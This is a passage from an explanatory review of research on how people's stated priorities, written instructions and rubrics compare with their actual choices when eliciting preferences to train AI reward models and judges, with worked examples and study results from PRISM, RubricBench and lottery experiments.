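The differences between people may matter more to a developer than the average. Some participants reported their weights almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted who would do well, including reasoning ability, experience of choosing homes or films, and questionnaires about how well people felt they understood themselves. A developer therefore can't find good self-reporters by asking raters how well they know themselves. Some of this variation may be measurement error, since each person's correlation is calculated from only nine pairs of numbers.

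The correlation can also be high when people make the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein described. The pharmacist's true weights are 50%, 25%, 17% and 8%. If she reported 37.5%, 25%, 21% and 17%, she would be halfway between the truth and an equal split, but the two lists would correlate perfectly. John and Edwards made the same objection in their review, using the example of two nearly equal weights that correlate perfectly with a pair in which one attribute gets almost all the weight. Morris and colleagues partly address this by reporting the average gap between stated and revealed weights, which was 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films on a scale from −1 to 1.

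People can probably identify their own criteria more easily when the options are laid out as tables of attributes. Morris and colleagues point out that real choices rarely come in this form, and that people may be less aware of an influence when nobody has labelled it. A chatbot's answer, for example, doesn't come with a score for clarity. This may be one reason for the mixed results Chen and colleagues found when they analysed ratings of chatbot answers in the public dataset PRISM. People's stated priorities matched their ratings on some measures of the same qualities but not on others.

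### How a poor estimate makes self-knowledge look worse

*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes a test of self-knowledge as a comparison of two reconstructions, one from a person's judgements and one from her own description. If they disagree, either reconstruction could be wrong.

The formula for the error of pairwise comparisons shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the pharmacist reports her four weights perfectly, and typical pairs of answers differ by two points on each feature. The earlier minimum of 4/n for the variance was for typical differences of one unit. With differences of two points, each revealed weight has an error of at least 1/√n after n comparisons. This noise limits how closely the revealed weights can correlate with her correct report:

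| Comparisons | Smallest error in each revealed weight | Correlation despite perfect self-knowledge, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.19 | about 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 0.88 |
| 400 | 0.05 | about 0.97 |

If she chose half as consistently, the second figure would fall from 0.88 to about 0.68. An inconsistent rater can therefore look as if she doesn't know her own criteria, even when she describes them perfectly.

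Farber's (2026) study of food choices is a likely example. Each of 471 people made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes. The attribute that appeared to matter most in a person's choices was the one they ranked first for only 12.9% of people, when random guessing would produce a match for 11%. Farber concludes that people have limited awareness of how they choose food. That may be true, but 27 choices can't reliably identify the most important of nine attributes, so many correct rankings would have been counted as mistakes.

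More data helps less if the features are closely correlated. In a second experiment by John and Edwards, diamonds with good colour usually had good clarity too (a correlation of 0.86). Each point of clarity added 20 to the price, but an ordinary regression on the 100 diamonds and their prices gave clarity a negative weight. A student who correctly said that clarity raised the price would have seemed wrong. When John and Edwards switched to ridge regression, which penalises large weights, the weight on clarity became positive.

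Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, measured how much of the mismatch comes from the method. Participants made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools with seven attributes such as graduation rate and test results. They then reported what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The researchers also simulated people who chose strictly according to these percentages, and estimated the simulated people's weights in the same way as the participants'.

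In the first three studies, stated and revealed weights correlated between 0.48 and 0.54 on average. The simulated people, who were designed to know their own weights perfectly, reached only 0.77 to 0.79. Dividing the human correlations by the simulated ones roughly corrects them to between 0.6 and 0.7. This may still be too low, because the simulated people never made mistakes. Real people who knew their weights but sometimes misjudged a school would have scored below 0.77.

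Cash and Oppenheimer are pessimistic and Morris and colleagues optimistic, but they calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues compared the nine attributes within each person. Someone can do well on this measure just by knowing that size matters more than décor to most people. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether people who reported giving it more weight than others did really gave it more. This is harder because knowing what most people care about doesn't help. The first measure is more relevant to a reward model that all users share, and the second to a personalised one.

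Cash and Oppenheimer estimate that, across all their studies, stated and revealed weights would have led to different schools in 16% to 21% of choices. Parents of teenagers reported their weights no more accurately than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. Like Morris and colleagues' result for experience, this suggests that people who know a subject well do not necessarily know how they judge it.

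### Why an importance rating needs a range

People who know their weights perfectly can still mislead a developer who asks how important a feature is, because importance depends on how much the feature varies.

The pharmacist values each point of accuracy at 0.6 and each point of brevity at 0.2. Suppose the assistant's answers score between 7 and 9 on accuracy and between 2 and 10 on brevity. Differences in accuracy then change an answer's overall score by up to 1.2 points, and differences in brevity by up to 1.6. She could truthfully say that accuracy is three times as important as brevity, because each point is worth three times as much, or that brevity is more important, because it affects these answers' scores more. Without a stated range, the developer can't tell which she means.

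Swing weighting removes the ambiguity. The developer describes an imaginary answer that has the worst score in the range on every feature, and asks the rater which feature she would most like to raise to its best score. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and she scores the other swings relative to it.

| Feature | Weight per point | Range of scores | Value of the full swing | Swing score | Swing score per point |
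|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 7 to 9 | 1.2 | 75 | 37.5 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 4 to 8 | 1.2 | 75 | 18.75 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 2 to 10 | 1.6 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Caution | 0.1 | 2 to 10 | 0.8 | 50 | 6.25 |

To recover the weights, the developer divides each swing score by the length of its range. The results, in the last column, have the same proportions as her true weights, 6 to 3 to 2 to 1. With the recovered weights, answer A beats answer B by 25 points. If the developer skipped the division and used the swing scores as weights per point, B would win by 175 points.

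Revealed weights have the same ambiguity when researchers report them as percentages. Cash and Oppenheimer use the usual convention of dividing the gap in value between an attribute's best and worst levels by the sum of these gaps over all attributes. Brevity accounts for 33% of the pharmacist's decisions under this formula, and accuracy accounts for 25%. The same person would have different percentages with a different set of answers.

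The method works only if people take the range into account. Suppose a new version of the assistant produces answers that score from 3 to 9 on accuracy. The swing in accuracy is now worth 3.6 points, so the pharmacist should raise its score from three quarters of brevity's score to two and a quarter times brevity's score. If she still gives it three quarters, the developer will divide 75 by the six-point range and conclude that a point of accuracy is worth no more to her than a point of brevity.

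Many people make this mistake, which decision analysts call range insensitivity. Von Nitzsch and Weber showed in 1993 that people adjust their importance judgements too little when the range changes. Fischer compared several methods in 1995 and found that general importance ratings were the least sensitive to range, swing weights were more sensitive, and direct trade-offs were the most sensitive.

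In a direct trade-off, the pharmacist would say how many points of accuracy are worth as much to her as three extra points of brevity. Her answer, one point, gives the ratio of the two weights in units that both sides understand. In a related method, pricing out, the researcher asks how much money a given improvement is worth, much as Whitfill and Slocum did with pairs of answers.

John and Edwards used both methods in their second diamond experiment, alongside rankings and importance scores. All of them predicted the students' price estimates about equally well. But every diamond attribute was on a scale from 0 to 10, so students who ignored the range would usually have given the right answer anyway. The result therefore doesn't show that the simpler questions are good enough in general.

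### Splitting a feature in two

The list of features also affects the answers. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people give more total weight to a part of the problem when the analyst describes it in more detail, an effect called splitting bias. If a developer replaces "accuracy" with "accuracy about doses" and "accuracy about interactions", the two together should get as much weight as accuracy did, but people usually give them more.

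One possible cause is that people start from an equal split and don't move far enough from it. Suppose the pharmacist's stated weights always lie halfway between an equal split and her true weights. With four features, the equal share is 25%, so she reports 37.5% for accuracy when the true figure is 50%. If the developer then divides accuracy into two halves worth 25% each, there are five features and the equal share is 20%. She reports 22.5% for each half, so her total for accuracy rises to 45% although her preferences haven't changed.

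The same habit would explain why people overstate minor cues. In this example with four features, she reports a weight of 17% for caution, twice its true share.

In the example, splitting accuracy happens to bring its weight closer to the true value, but splitting caution into "mentions side effects" and "advises seeing a doctor" would increase a weight that is already too high. Written rubrics often contain several criteria about the same quality, so the number of criteria may influence the weights experts assign. A developer can check for this by asking some raters to weight the whole feature and others to weight its parts.

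### Stated weights against conjoint analysis

Market researchers have compared stated weights with choices because they want to predict which product people will buy. Conjoint analysis infers weights from how people choose between whole products or rate them, as in the school study. In the self-explicated approach, people rate how desirable each version of an attribute is (a small, medium or large screen, for example) and then how much the attribute matters. For each product, the researcher multiplies the two ratings for every attribute and adds up the results.

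Srinivasan and Park combined the two methods in 1997. They used stated weights to find each person's most important attributes, asked conjoint questions about those, and merged the results. Contrary to their expectation, the stated weights alone predicted preferences slightly better than the combination did, although the difference was not statistically significant.

In 2011, Netzer and Srinivasan improved the self-explicated questions. A person first ranks the attributes, then divides a fixed number of points between two of them at a time. A program chooses each pair so that the answer gives as much information as possible. In tests on digital cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14, the new method predicted later choices significantly better than two adaptive forms of conjoint analysis, and better than the older questions.

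Dividing points also lets the researcher measure inconsistency, which a single importance rating does not. With the ranges in the swing table, the pharmacist should split 100 points 43 to 57 between accuracy and brevity, and 67 to 33 between brevity and caution. Together these imply a split of 60 to 40 between accuracy and caution. If she gives 75 to 25 when asked directly, the gap shows how imprecise her answers are.

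Stated weights can predict choices better than weights estimated from choices when there are few choices to estimate from, and market researchers rarely ask for many. Cash and Oppenheimer note that most studies of their type use 15 or fewer. Fifteen pairwise comparisons would leave an error of at least 0.26 in each of the pharmacist's weights, which is more than her whole weight on brevity, so even rough self-reports can be more accurate. A developer with hundreds of comparisons from each rater would have less to gain from asking for stated weights. Stated weights may also have done well in these tests because the later choices were between products with listed attributes, the setting where Morris and colleagues found that people know their weights well.

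### When equal weights are good enough

If rough weights predict well, a developer may not need to ask for weights at all. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called a linear formula "proper" if a statistician has chosen its weights to fit data. Bishop and Trout's example is a formula that predicts the quality of a red Bordeaux vintage from its age and the weather. Dawes showed that improper formulas, which give every feature the same weight, often predict about as well.

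One example he published in 1979 involved predicting the grades of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. The judges' predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. A regression reached 0.57 on students it had not been fitted to, and equal weights reached 0.60. The regression did worse than equal weights, which are not fitted to data, because it had fitted some of the noise in a small sample. But somebody still has to choose the features and know whether each one counts for or against.

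John and Edwards's review gives an example of how little the exact weights matter. Suppose four uncorrelated attributes have true weights of 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. Scores with equal weights correlate 0.944 with the true scores. If a person only ranks the attributes and the analyst assigns weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order, the correlation is 0.978.

The pharmacist's weights are less even, so equal weights do worse for her, with a correlation of 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, equal weights would pick the wrong answer in about 18% of random pairs. Ranking the four features raises the correlation to 0.98 and reduces the wrong picks to about 6%. Most of the benefit of knowing her weights comes from knowing their order. This calculation assumes that all four features vary by the same amount. If they don't, she should rank the swings.

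Equal weights fail when features conflict. Take only accuracy and brevity, with her weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and the same spread for both:

| Correlation between accuracy and brevity | Correlation of equally weighted scores with true scores |
|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.9 | 0.42 |

Any weights produce nearly the same ranking when accurate answers are also brief, but when they are long, equal weights cancel out most of the differences that matter to the rater. In the second diamond experiment, for example, equally weighted scores correlated 0.74 with the prices when two attributes rose together, but only 0.28 when two pairs of attributes were strongly opposed.

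Conflicts between features are more common among good options than among random ones. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. John and Edwards cite a proof by McClelland that removing all dominated options leaves a set whose features are strongly negatively correlated. Nobody needs weights to reject a dominated option, so people need them only to choose among the remaining options, where equal weights work worst.

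Training an AI system has a similar effect. As the system learns to avoid answers that are worse in every way, more of the remaining choices involve trading one quality for another, as in the choice between A and B. A scores 0.4 points higher than B under the pharmacist's own weights, but the two tie under equal weights and under weights based on her ranking.

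## Experiments that pit written instructions and rubrics against choices

People can describe their criteria in written instructions rather than as numbers, and have a language model apply them. Researchers test this by giving a model someone's instructions and comparing its decisions with the choices that person makes later. In the most direct test, two well-selected choices were as informative as a written paragraph. A rubric could be more useful because an AI judge can use it to grade any number of answers. However, people who write rubrics separately often give the same answer very different scores.

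### Thirteen lotteries and a paragraph

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with choices from the same people. The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a sure payment or an 80% chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Finally, they chose from each of 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices as the test.

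Participants had a reason to write their instructions carefully, because the AI system might follow them to pick the lottery that determined their bonus. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices, one given the 13 earlier choices and the other given only the instructions. Ellis and Huang also tried giving Claude less information, or a description of the person's preferences that Claude had written.

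| Information about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Two choices between harder pairs | About the same as the instructions |
| Claude's description, based on all 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Claude reached 65% without knowing anything about the person, partly because two of the 13 pairs had an obviously better option. The instructions added six percentage points to that, and the full set of choices added nine. A standard economic formula for attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so Claude seems to have used the choices about as well as the formula did.

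The two copies of Claude disagreed on about a quarter of the new choices, and one of them had to be right each time. The copy with the choices led by three points overall, so it was right in roughly 56% of these disagreements. But when Claude received both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of such conflicts. Another model, GPT-5.4, gave similar results in most respects but followed the instructions in only 49% of its conflicts. A developer who supplies both kinds of information therefore can't assume that a language model will rely more on the better one.

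### Whether people lacked words or self-knowledge

Claude's descriptions predicted new choices about as well as the choices themselves did, so text can contain the information that participants left out. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546. Words such as "highest" and "chance" were five times as common in the participants' instructions as in Claude's descriptions, while words such as "expected" and "value" were seven times as common in Claude's.

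Someone who writes that she chooses the highest chance of winning hasn't said how much larger a prize would have to be before she accepted a lower chance. Similarly, if the pharmacist asked for answers that are accurate but not too long, she wouldn't have said how much accuracy she would give up for a shorter answer. Her choice between a longer answer and a less accurate one would show which she prefers.

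But people can also leave out a trade-off because they don't know how they make it. Claude had no access to anyone's thoughts, so it looked for a pattern in 13 choices, much as a regression does, and described it. Participants could see the same choices, but may have missed the pattern, failed to describe it, or stopped writing after a minute. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people several descriptions and asking which one is theirs, as Reilly and Doherty did with judges' policies.

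Ellis and Huang's second piece of evidence is weaker. The more closely a participant's instructions resembled Claude's description in meaning, the more often predictions based on the two texts agreed. But the resemblance accounted for only about 2% of the variation in agreement, and about 1% of the variation in the gap between the two copies' accuracy. The quality of the description also depends on the model that writes it. GPT-5.4 reached 71% accuracy with its own descriptions, no better than with the participants' instructions, and 74% with Claude's.

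Written instructions did worst relative to choices for people whose choices departed from standard economic theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure payment to an 80% chance of a larger one. Dividing both chances by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of the smaller payment and a 20% chance of the larger one. Standard theory implies that she should still prefer the smaller payment, but many people switch to the larger one. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Choices predicted about seven points better than instructions for people with four reversals, but only about one point better for people with none, which could be chance.

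Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts and are therefore harder to describe. Careless choices could also produce reversals, but they would make people harder to predict from both instructions and choices, and don't obviously explain why predictions from the instructions lost more accuracy.

### Choosing between the two sources

Before making the new choices, each participant decided whether an AI system should act on their choices or on their instructions. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of participants picked the source that worked better for them, which was not significantly different from chance. Most picked the source they expected to work better, but their expectations were often wrong. On average, participants who picked their instructions expected them to predict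 better than their choices, but the instructions predicted worse.

This may understate what people know. The two copies of Claude disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 new choices, and those few determined which source counted as better. Someone who correctly judged that her instructions were the better guide would often have been scored as wrong by chance. With fewer than 200 people in the calculation, the true figure could also be slightly above 60%. Still, developers shouldn't expect much benefit from letting raters decide how to communicate their preferences.

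### How far lotteries resemble chatbot answers

The lottery experiment is in some respects a favourable test for written instructions. Every lottery was labelled with its average payment, variability, and best and worst outcomes, so participants had names for the features that might matter, whereas a chatbot's answer comes without such labels.

In other respects the experiment favours choices. A single attitude to risk accounts for much of how people choose between lotteries, which is why the economic formula did so well and two choices were so informative. The pharmacist has four weights, and 13 comparisons alone would leave large errors in the estimates of them. A language model could reduce these errors by starting from what most people want, as Claude did when it reached 65% with no information.

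The test questions also resembled the earlier ones. Seven of the 13 new pairs were old pairs with slightly different numbers or larger prizes, so Claude could often have predicted the new choice by repeating the old one. This similarity doesn't seem to explain the result, because the lead was just as large on the six pairs that used new probabilities. But it means we don't know how well either source would work for unfamiliar choices, such as those on a new topic.

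Which method takes less time depends on what raters compare. Reading two lotteries is quick, so two choices probably take less time than writing a paragraph. But if raters need seven minutes to compare two long answers, as they did in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, two comparisons take 14 minutes, and writing an equally informative paragraph would be quicker.

### Interviews conducted by a language model

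An earlier experiment suggests that people give better descriptions when someone asks them questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences, a method they called generative active task elicitation. Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: deciding which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like valid email addresses.

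In the interviews, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge. It adapted each new question to the earlier answers. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and for the article task, some labelled real articles as interesting or not. Everyone had up to five minutes. They then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 estimated how likely each person was to say yes to each case.

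Interviews led to better predictions than written paragraphs in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in all three tasks, although the difference for the moral question was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to find these questions less demanding than writing. In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. That may be noise, but some participants misstated their own rules. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu.

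Participants also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. People who had written about articles rated the coverage of their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average before they saw the test cases, and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral question, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Part of the fall may come from the wording, since the first question was about their preferences in general and the second was about the issues raised by particular examples. But we would also expect a fall if people remember a criterion only when they see a case where it matters.

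This suggests that showing people difficult cases before they finish writing would be an easy way to improve written instructions. It wouldn't fully solve the problem, because participants in the lottery study could look at 13 examples while they wrote and still left out useful information.

For articles, people who answered GPT-4's questions were also easier to predict than people who labelled articles, whereas in the lottery experiment choices were more informative than words. One likely reason is that articles cover a huge range of topics. A person can name the few that interest her in one reply, but each label shows her opinion of only one kind of article. GPT-4 could also ask about whatever the person had not yet mentioned, an advantage that Ellis and Huang's participants lacked.

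Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A current model might generate better questions, but it might also learn more from a paragraph or a set of labels.

### The case for eliciting a rubric

Unlike instructions like these, which describe one person's preferences, a rubric is meant to describe what makes an answer good for anyone who asks. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, argues that asking people for rubrics could scale better than learning a reward model from their comparisons. Human feedback is scarce, and even comparisons take a lot of concentration. If people can write the rubric directly, developers don't have to infer it, and AI judges can apply it to any number of answers.

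Singh's paper is a short overview without an experiment, and she admits that eliciting rubrics is not easy. Her argument depends on people writing down the criteria they would actually use, and on how widely each rubric applies. A reward model can score answers to new prompts, but a rubric about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets can't be used to grade an answer about film trivia. Task-specific rubrics therefore save effort when developers grade many answers to the same prompt. If they have only two answers to each of a thousand prompts, making a thousand comparisons is much less work than writing a thousand rubrics.

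### Testing human rubrics on other people's choices

The best evidence for Singh's view comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. For each prompt, they had experts write a rubric of yes-or-no questions, usually four to six, without seeing the answers. They then tested whether AI judges that applied these rubrics would choose the same answers as people had.

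Reward models and AI judges without rubrics mostly agreed with the human choice 40% to 50% of the time. The best of the judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%. Using the human rubrics raised accuracy by another 27 percentage points. People who had never seen the answers could therefore predict other people's choices fairly well by listing what a good answer needs. The models' rubrics mostly lacked requirements that the prompt only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon.

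However, the researchers picked pairs on which written criteria should do especially well. In many of them, the worse answer was at least 50% longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, but failed to do what the prompt asked. These features misled judges without rubrics, which is why some of them did worse than chance. These judges would do better on ordinary pairs, and a human rubric would help less. Pairs where both answers meet every requirement and differ only in style would be harder to judge with a checklist.

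The rubrics were also more polished than one person's first attempt. Two experts wrote separate drafts, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping the criteria both experts agreed on and removing subjective ones. The team also spot-checked rubrics on other answers to see whether the scores separated good answers from bad. Producing a rubric this way takes much more work than making a single choice.

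Individual writers may do worse. In the study by Shah and colleagues, only about half of the clinicians' rubrics reliably matched their writers' own choices, even though the clinicians had seen the medical notes before writing the rubrics.

Neither study shows whether rubrics save time. A fair test would have some raters write rubrics while others spend the same number of hours comparing answers, then measure how well each set of data predicts choices on new prompts. Li and colleagues gave their interviews and labelling tasks equal time, but they didn't test rubrics.

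### How much rubric writers differ

If a single expert's rubric is to replace many raters' comparisons, it shouldn't matter much which expert writes it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three people experienced in grading business-school work each wrote rubrics for the same ten questions. All three could read the case and the instructor's model solution. They wrote each rubric before seeing the AI-generated answer, then used it to grade that answer.

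The rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed by 3.6 items. Three graders and ten questions gave 30 pairs of scores, and the two scores were within ten percentage points of each other in only 14 pairs. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

The graders disagreed a lot, considering that they all had the same model solution. Experts who had to work out for themselves what a good answer looks like would probably disagree more. But ten questions are a small sample, and each grader scored only one answer per question. If two graders differ only in strictness, their rubrics may still rank several answers in the same order, which is what matters most when a developer uses rubrics to train an AI system.

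Disagreement about how to apply the criteria seems to be a smaller problem. In *iRULER* (2026), two English writing tutors graded the same work with a shared rubric. Their agreement was at least 0.80 on every criterion and 0.96 on the total score, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison with Patel and colleagues is rough because the tasks and measures differ, but it suggests that much of the variation arises when people decide what to put in the rubric.

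How people divide up their criteria can change the result even if they care about the same things. Suppose a checklist gives an answer one point for each quality on which it scores at least 7. Answer A gets points for accuracy and caution, and answer B gets points for accuracy, clarity and brevity. B wins 3 to 2, although the pharmacist's own weights favour A. If another writer splits "caution" into three items, and A satisfies all of them and B satisfies none, A wins 4 to 3. Neither writer chose any weights, but because each item is worth one point, the number of items on a subject acts as its weight.

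Patel and colleagues also used rubrics that gave every item the same weight, and they mention differences in how finely graders divided their criteria as one source of disagreement. Asking for explicit weights might help, but neither their study nor *RubricBench* tested whether the weights experts assign to rubric items match their choices.

Having experts approve a rubric that somebody else wrote doesn't solve the problem either. After their graders had used their own rubrics, Patel and colleagues showed them a rubric that a language model had derived from the model solution. The graders called it acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. Yet when an AI judge used that rubric, its scores were within ten points of a grader's own score in only 40% of cases. People seem willing to approve a sensible list of criteria even when it produces a different grade from the one they gave.

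In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics made five AI judges agree more with one another but did not make them agree more with people. The study measured how often the judges reached different verdicts on 75 criteria from three datasets. Of these, 34 came unchanged from the HealthBench test, and a language model produced the rest by splitting the other two datasets' rubrics into separate criteria. Precise wording reduces the variation between judges, but if a criterion is missing or wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

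### Criteria that writers leave out

Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) point out in *EVALAGENT* that people may leave a criterion out of written instructions because they don't know enough about the task to think of it, assume it is common knowledge, or want to save time. Someone who asks for help with an academic talk might not mention that it should focus on the big picture, and still be disappointed by a draft that lists every detail.

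Wadhwa and colleagues collected 310 requests from people who then wrote critiques of AI-generated responses to their own requests. The researchers compared the criteria in these critiques with lists of criteria that language models had produced from the requests.

| Source of the list | Average number of criteria | Share of the user's criteria covered |
|---|---|---|
| The request, split into its separate demands | 4 | 29% |
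| A language model's suggestions | 30 | 64% |
| Suggestions combined with expert advice from the web | 46 | 74% |

By this measure, people's requests contained less than a third of the criteria they used in their critiques. People don't try to list every criterion in a request, so a deliberately written rubric would cover more. Long lists are also more likely to match a criterion, and a language model decided what counted as a match. Even so, lists of nearly fifty criteria missed about a quarter of the users' criteria.

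Expert-written rubrics may also have gaps. Wadhwa and colleagues asked people to rate the usefulness of criteria from several sources on a scale from 1 to 3. Criteria from web advice averaged 2.46, slightly below the 2.69 for criteria that people had written or checked. Annotators considered 58% of the web criteria obvious, compared with 73% of the human criteria. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore warn against treating human lists as complete. They did not test whether adding the less obvious criteria would help a rubric better predict people's choices, and some of the advice may sound useful without affecting anyone's judgement.

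If the pharmacist forgets to put brevity in her rubric, the effect on training is the same as if she had said it doesn't matter. When she compares answers, brevity affects her choice whether or not she thinks of it, so a reward model may learn its weight. Her critiques can also reveal this preference, because an annoyingly long answer reminds her to complain about its length.

A developer could therefore ask raters to draft a rubric, show them answers that score highly on it, and have them add whatever is missing. This would resemble the interviews by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4 generated borderline cases. It would also take more of the experts' time, which would reduce the saving Singh hopes for.

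### Rubrics learned from comparisons

Developers can also train a language model to write rubrics whose scores reproduce people's choices. This puts the criteria into words without requiring raters to state them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* describes a model trained this way on experts' comparisons of research reports. Its rubrics gave the preferred report the higher score in 65.7% of new pairs. The researchers regard the 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper limit. If the test used the majority verdict of three experts, though, a very good model could exceed it, because a majority is more predictable than a single expert.

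The experts agreed more about law and regulation (0.50) than about the arts (0.35), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single rubric can therefore represent their shared judgement better in some fields than in others, whoever writes it.

The dataset took almost 17,000 expert judgements to collect. This approach makes the reward model's criteria readable, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons people have to make.

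## Stated priorities and actual ratings in large feedback datasets

Most of the psychologists' participants chose between options with labelled attributes, such as homes or diamonds. Testing whether people also know how they judge a chatbot's prose requires raters who have scored many answers and reported what matters to them. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains both scores and stated priorities, and Chen and colleagues compared them in October 2026. People's stated priorities hardly predicted which measurable features of an answer they rewarded. Length had the most weight of these features, although nobody had asked the raters about it.

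### What people did in PRISM

Participants in PRISM first rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how important certain qualities were in an AI model's answers. Chen and colleagues used seven of these qualities: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity and fit with the participant's own values. Helpfulness had the highest average rating (89.6), just ahead of factuality (88.7), and fit with values had the lowest (54.2).

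Participants then had up to seven conversations, with a median of six. In each one they wrote an opening prompt, up to four AI models answered it, and they scored every answer from 1 to 100. Afterwards they rated how well their favourite answer did on each of the seven qualities, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. The analysis covers 1,396 people's scores for 29,347 answers to opening prompts from 21 models.

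The answers were very short for a chatbot, with a median of 57 words in the analysis. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, according to the follow-up study *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Someone who scores everything generously may also write prompts that invite long answers, which would make length seem to raise scores. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers only when the same person had scored them in the same conversation. Suppose the pharmacist gives a 40-word answer 50 points and an 80-word answer 60, while a more generous colleague gives the same two answers 80 and 90. Both gave the longer answer ten more points, and the comparison uses only this difference.

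The method is a version of policy capturing, with one set of weights for everyone:

score = c + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + m + p + error

Here c is a separate constant for each conversation, which accounts for how generously the person rates and how difficult the prompt is. The x values are twelve features that a computer measured from the text. Each β is the weight on one feature, in rating points per standard deviation of that feature among answers to the same prompt. The constant m depends on which AI model wrote the answer, and p depends on where the answer appeared on the screen.

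Chen and colleagues designed seven features to match the seven qualities in the survey. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words such as names, and for safety they counted cautionary phrases. The other five features had no counterpart in the survey. These are some of the weights:

| Feature of the text | Matching quality in the survey | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
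| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from cut-offs and repetition | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Numbers and names | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, but it explained only a small part of the scores, since the best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. The AI model and screen position accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding all twelve features raised this to 26%.

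Later in each conversation, when participants scored two answers from the same AI model, the weight on length was only 1.84. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from differences between models that the constants did not remove. The weight may also be lower because two answers from one model differ less in length.

Raters may care about information and use length as a sign of it, much as a doctor in the lens model uses blood pressure as a sign of disease. They tended to describe longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and in an answer of 57 words an extra sentence often adds something useful. The same people might well prefer the shorter of two answers of about a thousand words. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those on a subject of the participant's choice, and it rose with the length of the prompt.

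### Whether priorities predict weights

If people know their own criteria, those who care more about a quality should reward it more. To test this, Chen and colleagues let each weight depend on the person's priorities:

weight on feature k for person i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

S is the priority a person gives the matching quality, relative to the other six. It is her importance rating for that quality minus the average of her seven ratings, all divided by their standard deviation. This makes someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 comparable to someone who uses the whole slider. The researchers left out the 33 people who gave all seven qualities the same rating, because they had no relative priorities. A positive γ means that people who give a quality more priority also reward the matching feature more.

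The average γ over the seven qualities was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true average could easily be zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the stated priorities among people, about 17% of the shuffles produced an average at least as high.

An average γ of 0.09 is also small compared with how much people differ. The researchers' estimates of the stable differences between people in these seven weights average about 1.7 rating points. If priorities predicted those differences perfectly, γ would be at least 1.7, so 0.09 implies a correlation of roughly 0.05 or less. These estimates are rough, but the comparable correlations in Cash and Oppenheimer's school studies were about 0.5.

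Only for helpfulness did stated priorities show much sign of matching actual ratings. People who rated helpfulness as more important gave more weight to similarity with the prompt, but this relationship was statistically significant only for their raw importance ratings, not for their relative priorities.

### Better measures of the same qualities

A weak match is hard to interpret if the text features don't measure what people had in mind. An answer full of wrong dates would score well on "numbers and names", and this feature had almost no association with participants' ratings of factuality (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Cautionary phrases were no more closely associated with ratings of safety.

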